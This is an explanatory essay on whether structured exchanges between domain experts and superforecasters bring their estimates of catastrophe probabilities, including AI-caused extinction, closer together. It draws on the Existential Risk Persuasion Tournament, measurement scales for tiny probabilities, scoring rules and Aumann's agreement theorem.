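# Whether structured exchange between opposing forecasters produces convergence on catastrophe probabilities

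## The question and the ways it has been studied

Catastrophe forecasting means estimating the probability of events that would kill a large share of humanity, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over an advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Well-informed people give very different estimates for the same event, sometimes differing by a factor of ten or more. Researchers have therefore arranged structured exchanges in which forecasters state their probabilities, read or hear each other's reasons, and may then revise their estimates. They want to know whether the estimates converge, and why they often do not.

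The best-known case is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 or reduce the world's population below 5,000. According to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI, the median AI expert's estimate at the end of the tournament was 3%, while the median estimate among superforecasters, generalists with strong records on short-run questions, was 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, shifted neither group's estimates much.

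In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), FRI's research director explained why he thought such numbers were worth collecting. Karger said that congressional hearings and policy workshops on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter, but the people in them rarely state the probability they are assuming. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation since the 1960s, and he wanted a comparable record of forecasts about extinction.

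### Why people expected argument to help

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered a forecasting contest sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence services in the early 2010s. The team used the word for the most accurate 2% of its forecasters. AI Impacts notes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that these people typically stayed in the top 2% afterwards, which would be unlikely if luck had put them there. Their record covers mainly short-term geopolitical and economic questions. Hadshar cautions that there is little evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects such as AI, or to events decades away.

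Domain experts are people chosen for their knowledge of a subject such as nuclear policy, biosecurity or AI. Most in the 2022 tournament worked in universities, research laboratories or think tanks. Participants who discussed FRI's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted the sorting procedure: two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third rater helped settle disagreements. The label therefore indicates knowledge of a field but not how well the person predicts.

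FRI described the two groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge", and the hope was that the tournament would lead them to share what they knew. A biosecurity specialist knows what it takes to make a pathogen spread, while a superforecaster has practice in turning many considerations into a number and knows how often confident predictions of upheaval have failed. Once each has explained what they know, both have the same information, which removes one obvious reason for their disagreement. The blog Astral Codex Ten described the plan similarly, saying that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill should lead the two groups to converge on good predictions.

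The tournament's designers, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, were more guarded. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which set out the method before the tournament began, they gave even odds that mixed teams would outperform teams of only generalists or only specialists. They expected generalists to predict better and specialists to be better at naming early warning signs. They also expected specialists to raise more false alarms that suited their own theories.

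### What a probability of extinction means

The 3% probability of extinction by 2100 is a degree of belief, since nobody can count how many worlds out of a thousand end that way. A degree of belief measures how confident a person is, and it shows in the bets they would think fair. Someone who is 80% sure that a friend will arrive by seven should be content to stake £4 against £1 on it. Two people can have different degrees of belief about when the friend will arrive without either having made a mistake in arithmetic.

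A prior is the probability a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Suppose two parents each have a feverish child and a home flu test. One parent, in July, puts the chance of flu at 5%. The other, in the middle of a January outbreak, puts it at 50%. Both tests come back positive, and a positive result is ten times as likely with flu as without it. The first parent should now put the chance of flu at about 34% and the second at about 91%. They have seen the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, but they still disagree because their priors were different. Forecasters of catastrophe may disagree for the same reason, and they have nothing as simple as the time of year to explain where their priors came from.

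Forecasters also differ in how they build an estimate. The outside view starts from how often similar things have happened. A woman about to open a restaurant takes this view when she asks how many new restaurants in her town closed within three years. The inside view starts from the causal steps by which this particular thing could happen. She takes that view when she thinks about her rent, her chef and the foot traffic on her street. It is sensible to use both, but the outside view needs a set of past cases to count, and for some catastrophes it is hard to decide which cases to include. Astral Codex Ten noted that the two groups in the 2022 tournament gave similar answers wherever there was a clear historical record, for instance on global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened.

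The terms "outside view" and "inside view" also have a second use, which causes confusion. Astral Codex Ten uses "outside view" to mean deferring to experts against one's own judgement, and "inside view" to mean sticking to that judgement. This second use is about whom to trust, which is a separate matter from using base rates, since a forecaster can rely entirely on base rates without deferring to anyone.

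### Four formats for exchanging reasons

Organisers have used four main formats, which differ in what participants see of each other, what earns credit, and whether anyone is trying to reach agreement.

| Format | What participants see | Anonymity | What earns credit | Is agreement a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament | Forecasts and written reasons of teammates, later of other teams | Partial: mostly usernames | Accuracy, and reasons that improve other people's forecasts | No, though persuasion is |
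| Delphi panel | A statistical summary of the group's answers, with unattributed reasons | Full | Usually nothing beyond taking part | Yes, in the original form |
| Adversarial collaboration | The opponents' whole case, in writing and in conversation | Usually none between the parties | A fair account of the other side, and a test both accept | No |
| Facilitated workshop | One another, in a room or on a call | Usually none, though first estimates may be private | Usually nothing tied to accuracy | It varies |

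**The persuasion tournament** is the newest. Earlier forecasting tournaments paid for accuracy alone, which works when answers arrive within a year or so. In their 2022 paper Karger and colleagues argued that this was a poor fit for existential risk, where feedback is slow and policymakers want reasons as well as numbers. They proposed to reward explanations too, and to do it by measuring what happens to the people who read them. Let *p* be a reader's forecast before seeing an explanation, Δ the change afterwards, and *y* the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The explanation earns

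(*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + Δ − *y*)²,

averaged over its readers. If a reader goes from 30% to 50% and the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25 and the writer gains 0.24. If the event does not happen, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and the writer loses 0.16. A merely eloquent explanation can therefore cost its author points.

The scoring formula can't yet be applied to questions about 2100 because their outcomes aren't known. For long-run questions, the organisers of the 2022 tournament instead used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say and were scored on the accuracy of those predictions. This rewards forecasters for understanding the other side's views, even if they think those views are wrong. The order of work also kept the first forecasts independent. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological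 Risk* (2023) reports that participants forecast alone, then in groups of their own type, then in mixed groups, and finally after seeing other groups' forecasts and discussion. One participant, commenting on FRI's announcement, remembered the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and said no real connection formed with them.

**The Delphi panel** is much older. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed it at RAND in the 1950s and 1960s. A photograph published by INFORMS, *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*, shows participants sitting in separate cubicles. The method was meant to produce agreement from the beginning. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wanted the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three features: anonymous opinions,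 controlled feedback between rounds, and a group answer in the form of a statistic.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. After a round, the organisers calculate the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and invite anyone outside it to defend or reconsider their answer. Dalkey reports that the spread of answers usually shrinks markedly from round to round. This is the strongest record of convergence among the four formats, but the procedure itself encourages convergence. Only people outside the range are asked to justify their answers, and they can avoid writing more defences by moving towards the middle. The spread may therefore narrow because outliers heard good reasons to change their answers or because they tired of defending them.

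The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed adversarial collaboration in the early 2000s to replace the usual sequence of critique, reply and rejoinder in academic journals, which he found hostile and unproductive. Opponents would instead design a study together. The central requirement, as Karger and colleagues restate it in the 2022 paper, is that the parties agree beforehand on the evidence that would change their minds.

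An adversarial collaboration can fail before any evidence comes in. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the Good Judgment Project, tried one in 2013 with Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events. They lacked a common question to disagree on, and they never finished their joint paper. Part of the trouble was that Taleb preferred "anti-fragility", which means arranging institutions so that they gain from shocks and disorder, and Tetlock did not accept it as a substitute for estimating probabilities.

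The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) applied the format to AI risk in 2023. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, covers 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI who spent eight weeks reading background material, writing forecasts and debating online and by video call. The organisers asked them to understand why they disagreed and to look for cruxes, which here were mostly questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would shift their estimates for 2100. The organisers did not ask them to agree, so participants could complete the task by clearly explaining the gap between their forecasts, even if it did not narrow.

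**The facilitated workshop** is the least standardised. It grew out of decision analysis and engineering safety studies, where analysts asked experts to estimate failure probabilities for events with little or no record. A facilitator typically collects private estimates, shows the group how they differ, leads a discussion and asks for new estimates. Some facilitators then press the group to agree on a single answer, while others average the second-round estimates without resolving the disagreement. Participants can interrupt, ask what a colleague meant and quickly clear up misunderstandings, which was harder in the tournament's comment threads. But they also know who in the room is senior, and Delphi's inventors chose questionnaires over meetings to remove such face-to-face pressure.

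### Movement, convergence and accuracy

Reports of these exchanges often conflate three results: that estimates changed, that they moved closer together, and that they became more accurate.

Movement in forecasts is the easiest result to observe but also to misread, because people revise for reasons that have nothing to do with their opponents. Six of the concerned participants in FRI's 2023 project lowered their estimates while it ran. Three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They would presumably have learned of that attention without taking part in the project.

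Convergence means that the distance between people's or groups' forecasts shrinks, and the amount of shrinkage depends on the scale used to measure it. If one forecaster starts at 10% and another at 1%, and both halve their estimates after a discussion, the gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 4.5. But the first forecaster still thinks the event is ten times as likely as the second does, so the distance hardly changes on the log-odds scale, which tracks proportional differences when probabilities are small.

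Accuracy depends on how close an estimate is to what happens, so it can worsen as forecasters converge or improve while they still disagree. Suppose two forecasters put an event at 20% and 60%, and it later occurs. If discussion had brought them both to 30%, their average squared error would have risen from 0.40 to 0.49. If it had moved them to 50% and 90%, their error would have fallen to 0.13, although they would have remained 40 points apart. Karger and colleagues similarly warned in their 2022 paper that agreement within a team may reflect a shared misconception.

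For most of these catastrophes, researchers can currently measure only whether forecasts move and converge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the short-run forecasts from 2022 and reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. That result gives no strong reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100. Astral Codex Ten remarked that even survival to 2100 would tell us little about who had been right. A person who gave extinction a 3% chance expected survival with probability 0.97, and a person who gave it 0.38% expected survival with probability 0.9962, so survival would favour the second by a factor of only about 1.03.

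## Measuring disagreement when the probabilities are very small

How much an exchange brought forecasters together can depend on how the gap between them is measured. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, sceptical and concerned participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, a third as a ratio and a twelfth in log-odds.

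### Three scales for one gap

The gap in percentage points is the larger estimate minus the smaller. Here it fell from 24.9 points to 19.9, or by about 20%. Almost all of that fall came from the concerned group, which moved by 5 points while the sceptics moved by 0.02. Changes in estimates that stay below 1% barely affect this gap. If the sceptics had ended at one in a million, it would have been 20.0 points instead of 19.9.

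Percentage points are still worth reporting because expected losses are proportional to them. For an event that would kill all eight billion people alive, a change of five percentage points in its probability changes expected deaths by 400 million, while a change of 0.02 points changes them by 1.6 million. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention therefore has good reason to care more about the concerned group's revision than about the sceptics'.

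The ratio of the larger estimate to the smaller falls from 250 to 167, or by a third. The sceptics' revision does affect this measure, since going from 0.10% to 0.12% is a rise of a fifth. But the ratio changes if the organisers ask about the opposite event. At the start, the sceptics gave a 99.9% chance of no catastrophe and the concerned group gave 75%, so the ratio for that question was only 1.3.

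The log-odds gap doesn't have this problem. The log-odds of a probability *p* are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

which is 0 at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. The starting medians have log-odds of −6.907 and −1.099, a gap of 5.81. The final medians have log-odds of −6.724 and −1.386, a gap of 5.34. That is a fall of 0.47, or about 8%, and the sceptics account for 0.18 of it. Asking about the absence of a catastrophe would only flip the signs.

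Log-odds are also the natural scale for evidence. A piece of evidence changes people's log-odds by the same amount, whatever they believed before, provided they agree on how strongly it favours the claim. The two parents with the flu tests started at 5% and 50% and ended at 34.5% and 90.9%. In percentage points their gap grew from 45 to 56, which looks as if the test increased their disagreement. In log-odds the gap was 2.94 before and after, because the result raised both parents' log-odds by 2.30.

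The drawback is that log-odds don't measure how much a change in probability matters in practice. A forecaster who goes from one in a billion to one in ten million moves about as far on this scale as one who goes from 1% to 50%, but only the second change would alter many plans.

The gap between the groups can even shrink on one scale and grow on another. The last two rows of this table are invented results for the same two groups.

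| Medians | Gap in percentage points | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 0.10% and 25% | 24.9 | 250 | 5.81 |
| After: 0.12% and 20% | 19.9 | 167 | 5.34 |
| If both had fallen: 0.05% and 20% | 20.0 | 400 | 6.21 |
| If both had risen: 1% and 30% | 29.0 | 30 | 3.75 |

If both groups had become less worried, they would have converged in percentage points and diverged on the other two scales. If both had become more worried, the reverse would have happened. Calculating the value of discrimination, which measures how much the answer to a question should change the gap between two people's forecasts, requires the same choice of scale.

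This problem arose when Karger compared results from the 2022 tournament in an interview published by Luisa Rodriguez and Harris. Domain experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and superforecasters gave 1%. For a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The experts' probability was six times the superforecasters' for extinction but only about twice theirs for catastrophe. Rodriguez, who was interviewing Karger, took the smaller ratio to mean that the groups were closer to agreement on catastrophe. In percentage points, they were further apart on catastrophe, with a gap of 11 points compared with 5 for extinction.

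### The people around the median

The medians of two groups don't show how much forecasts vary within each group. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports the quartiles of forecasts for AI-caused extinction in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more, so the middle half of their forecasts spans a factor of 48. The medians of the AI experts and the superforecasters, 3% and 0.38%, differ by a factor of 8. In log-odds, the middle half of the experts' forecasts spans 4.0 and the gap between the medians is 2.1. Many AI experts therefore disagreed more with each other than the typical expert did with the typical superforecaster.

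The spread within a group can also change while the medians stay the same. If discussion pulls the members of each group towards their own median, both groups become more uniform and fewer people are left between the two medians. Reporting only the medians would not show this, and neither would reporting only the spread of the whole sample, which might even shrink if the outliers moved closer to the rest.

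Another measure uses everyone's answers by matching each member of one group with each member of the other and counting the share of pairs who ended closer together than they began. Two groups of eleven make 121 pairs, and one person with an extreme estimate appears in only 11 of them, so they can't dominate the result as they could an average. But the measure counts a pair who closed their gap slightly the same as a pair who reached agreement. It also depends on the scale, since a pair who go from 0.10% and 25% to 0.05% and 20% are closer in percentage points but further apart in log-odds. And because each person appears in 11 pairs, the share of pairs that converged can make a change sound broader than it was. If three concerned participants lower their estimates towards the sceptics and nobody else moves, 33 of the 121 pairs, or 27%, get closer.

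### Medians, means and near-zero answers

Organisers must also choose how to turn a group's answers into one number. Suppose five forecasters give 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 30%. Their median is 0.4%, and their mean is 6.5%, nearly all of which comes from the last person. If that person lowers their forecast to 10% after a discussion, the mean drops to 2.5% but the median stays at 0.4%, so a report that gave only the medians would show no change.

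Some researchers prefer the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers and so stops the highest one from dominating. For these five people it is 0.47%, close to the median. But a very low answer can dominate the geometric mean, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. If the lowest forecaster says one in a billion instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean falls tenfold, to 0.047%, although the median stays the same and the mean barely changes.

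Some participants in the 2022 tournament entered exactly zero for extinction risks. Among the superforecasters' nonzero answers on AI-caused extinction by 2100, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. An analyst who wants a geometric mean has to drop the zeros or replace them with a tiny number. Whether that number is one in a million or one in a trillion can affect the result more than the participants' discussion does.

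In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay entered in a contest on AI forecasts, Bates argued that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and preferred to show the whole distribution. That advice works well for describing a range of opinion, which is why most of these studies lead with medians, but less well for deciding what to do. Someone who thinks each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right should prepare for a 6.5% risk, because the one-in-five chance that the risk is 30% accounts for most of the expected harm. Medians are better for judging whether typical participants converged, but they can hide a change in the answers that matter most for policy.

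### Why resolved questions teach so little at this end

In many fields, people who disagree can wait and see who scores better. The usual score is the squared error, often called the Brier score, and lower is better. If one forecaster gives an event 0.1%, another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen, their scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001, a difference of about 0.0001. If they give 60% and 70% to an ordinary event that happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.09, a difference of 0.07. That one ordinary question separates their scores as much as about 700 rare events that don't occur.

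The logarithmic score separates the two forecasters better. Each forecaster's score is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Their scores differ by 0.009 on a rare event that doesn't occur and by 0.15 on the ordinary question, so it takes 17 such rare events to match the difference from the ordinary question.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a stronger version of this point with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different sets of events. They asked how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that F scores better than G.

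Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. Only a fraction ε of events have a true probability below the floor. On those events, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score, so averaged over all events it is of order ε² and ε³ respectively. Scores vary by luck much more than this, with a variance of about 0.1 per question. Detecting this advantage therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions (a hundred million) with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) with the Brier score.

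These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would get identical scores on the 99% of events where they agree, and much of the luck would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, about 1,000 of them on events with a probability below 1%. That is still far more than any real record contains; the Forecasting Research Institute's accuracy study of the 2022 tournament, for example, had 38 resolved questions.

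Underestimates are easier to catch than overestimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this gives people who are unsure a reason to answer from the high end of their range. They also argued that a scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of the values they consider possible, while the median may be closer to what most people would call their belief. When those values cover several orders of magnitude, the mean can be many times the median, so two forecasters with the same uncertainty could give very different numbers if one reports the mean and the other the median.

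### How noisy are tiny probabilities?

Karger said in the interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The clearest evidence comes from a survey of 912 college graduates that the organisers ran alongside the 2022 tournament. When asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

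In a follow-up, the organisers asked people from the same sample to fill in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". Respondents first saw ten examples with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

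The answers had dropped by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. In log-odds, the drop for extinction from any cause was about 13.6, more than twice the 5.81 gap between the sceptics and the concerned group.

The organisers introduced the 1-in-X format and the examples together, so this result can't show how much of the drop came from each. Respondents who read the examples about lightning and presidents were reminded that very small probabilities exist, and also saw some large values of X they could copy. A cleaner test would give both groups the same examples, written as percentages for one and as odds for the other. The result also doesn't show which answers were more accurate.

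The ratio between the two risks was similar in both formats. The median for AI-caused extinction was two-fifths of the median for extinction from any cause when people gave percentages, and half of it when they gave odds. Respondents seem to have had a rough idea of how the risks compared but almost no idea of their absolute size.

Research on how people read risks is consistent with this. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* presented the same risk in several formats and found that "1 in x" raised the perceived risk by 30 percentage points compared with a plain percentage, while "x in 100" raised it by 11. If 1 in 1,000 feels more alarming than 0.1%, a person trying to express mild concern may give a lower probability in odds than in percentages. That could explain the direction of the public's shift, but hardly its size. The effect also appeared to weaken at around 0.1%, the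 lowest risk in that experiment.

*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* covers how people give numerical estimates, which is closer to what forecasters do. Hillgoers estimated the chance of an avalanche at each danger level, and in some cases their average answers were lower when they gave frequencies out of 100 than when they gave a percentage chance. But the median answers ran from 5 to 90, well above the range that matters here, and the slider accepted only whole numbers, so nobody could have recorded 0.1%.

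*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but advises against comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators. Some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Using a fixed denominator, such as the number per million, would avoid this.

Experts and superforecasters probably handle odds better than the public. Many of the experts also had settled views before the tournament, so a question's wording was less likely to affect their answers. But the organisers ran the odds comparison only on the public sample, so the size of the effect on the other groups is unknown.

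Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it, so asking the question changes the answer. Some advocates of precaution conclude that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the lower figure as the higher one. Stan Pinsent replied to Morris that the errors are probably mostly overestimates, because people rarely think about one-in-a-hundred-million events and use 0.001% to mean "as unlikely as anything gets".

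Morris wanted to study the matter empirically. The institute planned to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves when they judge tiny probabilities, and to test them in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. It also planned to ask for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

### How large must a change be?

The error that question format introduces into measured convergence depends on the measure and on which groups are affected, so the size of the format effect can't be used directly as a margin of error. If a percentage box makes everyone answer ten times too high, both before and after the discussion, the ratio between two groups' estimates is unchanged and the log-odds gap is nearly unchanged, but the gap in percentage points is ten times too large. A bias that affects only one group is more serious,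 and people whose real estimates are far below 1% are the most likely to be affected by a format that discourages small answers.

Random variation matters more for judging a change. Suppose each person's estimate would typically vary by a factor of two if they answered again a few weeks later without learning anything new, which is a standard deviation of about 0.69 in log-odds. With eleven people in each group, and averaging their log-odds in each round, the change in the gap between the groups would have a standard error of about 0.42. The gap actually fell by 0.47. For the fall to reach the customary two standard errors, the groups would have had to end at something like 0.15% and 17.5%. The example uses medians, which would usually be noisier than these averages.

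The factor of two is an assumption, and forecasters who remember their earlier answers will probably vary less. A control group that answered twice with no exchange in between would show the real figure and how much estimates drift because of the news. Without one, a change in the sceptics' median from 0.10% to 0.12% (1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 830) is too small to interpret, because a couple of people rounding differently could produce it.

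### Are the numbers worth comparing at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think these estimates have a more basic problem than noise. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases or to a trusted model. Asteroid impacts have both, since astronomers have counted thousands of small ones and physics links size to damage. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no such model, so forecasters must rely on their own judgement. A good record on elections is weak evidence that they can forecast such a different event. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates are guesses and that governments should not base policy on them. They reposted the essay in 2026, adding that newer estimates were no more rigorous.

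They also gave a reason to distrust convergence if it appears. The 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts of long-run risks. Its medians are now public, so participants in a later tournament could do well by starting from those medians and adjusting slightly. The range of estimates would then narrow even if nobody had learned anything about the risk.

In a *Financial Times* column of September 2026, Tim Harford described the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses are observable, and Harford thought they might provide evidence about the larger ones. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubted that this works for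 extinction, because deaths caused by AI are too few to fit a reliable trend, and any trend would describe current systems when the worry is about future ones.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes asking for more than a single probability. Its example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, you would estimate the probability of a star at 1/3. But you know of only one star among the six sides, so your Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility, what the evidence against leaves open, is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance.

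Applied to AI risk, each person divides a total of 1 between certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance. The implied probability is C/(C + N). Lohn shows that the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% could then rest on the same Belief:

| | C (Belief) | N | Ignorance | Plausibility (1 − N) | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
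| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |

If these were the real figures, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it and how much is unknown. A debate about the case for catastrophe would then not address their disagreement. The organisers asked only for probabilities, so nobody knows whether these are the real figures. Lohn himself thought the two groups' arguments suggested different levels of Belief.

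The proposal also reintroduces the problem with tiny numbers. If a concerned forecaster's certainty of catastrophe were 0.001 instead of 0.0005, with N unchanged, the implied probability would rise from 25% to 40%. Lohn acknowledges that combining several people's answers is also difficult. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and assign the rest of their certainty to safety, one standard rule gives a Plausibility of 0.04 and another gives 0.32, because only one treats conflict between experts as ignorance. He also concedes that people may be less accurate with these quantities than with probabilities, which they have practised more. Asking how strong the evidence is on each side could still help opponents find where they differ, even without the calculations.

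Forecasters reply that without numbers nobody can tell where a disagreement lies, or whether there is one. Rodriguez pointed out to Karger that "AI risk is high" might mean 2%, 40% or 80%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They use her remark to show how differently people interpret the same figure, since 15% is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. But the example also supports the forecasters, because if Khan had given only the label, Narayanan and Kapoor could not have known that she meant something so different by it.

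The experts put the probability of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at 0.004%, and the superforecasters gave almost exactly the same figure. This rules out the explanation that the experts were simply more worried about everything. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that before the tournament he thought this might be the case, perhaps because the experts were bad at judging low probabilities. Both groups may have relied on the same published estimates, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is good at judging small probabilities. It does show that they could agree on a very small probability when there was a historical record to work from, and that their disagreement about AI and nuclear war needs a more specific explanation.

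## When rational forecasters should agree

The experts and superforecasters of the 2022 tournament gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes, but discussion did not bring them together on AI. A theorem from the 1970s implies that fully rational people would have ended in agreement on both, provided that four premises hold:

1. They share a prior, so they would give the same probability if they had the same information.
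2. Each of them updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence.
3. They report their estimates honestly.
4. Their current estimates are common knowledge: each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

People who meet all four conditions can't knowingly disagree. If forecasters still disagree, they fail to meet at least one condition, and what more discussion could achieve depends on which one.

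### Aumann's theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved the theorem in a four-page paper. He started with a set of possible states of the world, over which two people have the same prior *p*. Each person's information sorts the states into groups, called cells. A person learns which cell contains the true state but can't tell the states within that cell apart. If the true state is ω and person *i*'s cell is *Pᵢ*(ω), that person's probability for an event *A* is

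*qᵢ* = *p*(*A* ∩ *Pᵢ*(ω)) / *p*(*Pᵢ*(ω)),

the share of the cell's prior probability that falls within *A*. The theorem states that if it is common knowledge at ω that *q*₁ = *a* and *q*₂ = *b*, then *a* = *b*.

The proof begins with a set of states *M* that contains ω and consists of whole cells for both people. Throughout *M*, the first person's estimate is *a* and the second person's is *b*. Such a set exists because the two estimates are common knowledge. In each of the first person's cells in *M*, a share *a* of the probability falls within *A*. The same is therefore true of *M* as a whole, so *p*(*A* ∩ *M*) = *a* × *p*(*M*). Likewise, the second person's cells give *p*(*A* ∩ *M*) = *b* × *p*(*M*), so *a* and *b* must be equal.

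Aumann illustrated the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people consider every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The exchange is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other made. An estimate of 2/3 could come from one head or from three heads and a tail, so the listener can't tell how much evidence is behind it. Aumann's result implies that the two would keep exchanging revised estimates until the estimates matched. A forecaster who hears "3%" has the same difficulty, since the figure could come from a decade of research or an afternoon's reading.

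### Reaching agreement by exchanging numbers

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, described how two people could reach common knowledge of each other's probabilities. The two share a common prior, and each person's private information can take only finitely many forms. They take turns announcing their current probabilities for an event, and each revises after hearing the other. They always reach the same probability after a finite number of rounds, even if they never mention their evidence.

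An example with the same structure as one of Aumann's shows how this works. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and asks Ann and Ben for the probability that it is the 1 or the 4. Ann knows only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben knows only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1.

Ann says 1/2. She would say that whatever the card was, so Ben learns nothing. He knows that the card isn't the 4, which leaves three possibilities, and he says 1/3. Ann can tell from his answer that the card isn't the 4, but she already knew it was low, so she says 1/2 again. If the card had been the 3, Ann would have worked that out from Ben's answer and said 0, so Ben rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2.

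Ann and Ben could each have worked out the other's first estimate before anyone spoke, but they would still have disagreed. Ben wasn't sure that Ann knew his estimate, because if she had held a high card, she couldn't have told whether he would say 1/3 or 1. This is why the theorem requires the estimates to be common knowledge, not just known to both people.

A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong contrasts this process with haggling. Ben considered what Ann must have seen to give her figure, rather than moving towards it to be accommodating. The theory doesn't generally predict that two people who reason this way will meet in the middle, and they can even move outside the range of their first estimates. In one of the review's examples, two people have each seen one toss of a coin, possibly the same one, and both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. After one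 announces 90%, both go to about 94%.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that people have used all their information. Suppose two people each roll a fair die in private and both get a 6. Each puts the probability that the rolls match at 1/6, as they would after any roll, so neither learns anything when they exchange probabilities. If one of them mentioned the 6, the other would raise their estimate to 100%.

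Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, and that a single exchange of estimates almost always leads to the answer full sharing would have given. For example, if the dice are slightly unfair, with face probabilities from 16.4% to 17.0%, a listener can work out the roll from a person's exact estimate. But someone who rounded to the nearest whole percentage would say 17% after most rolls, and the listener would learn very little. Forecasters also round their estimates, so they have good reason to exchange arguments as well as numbers.

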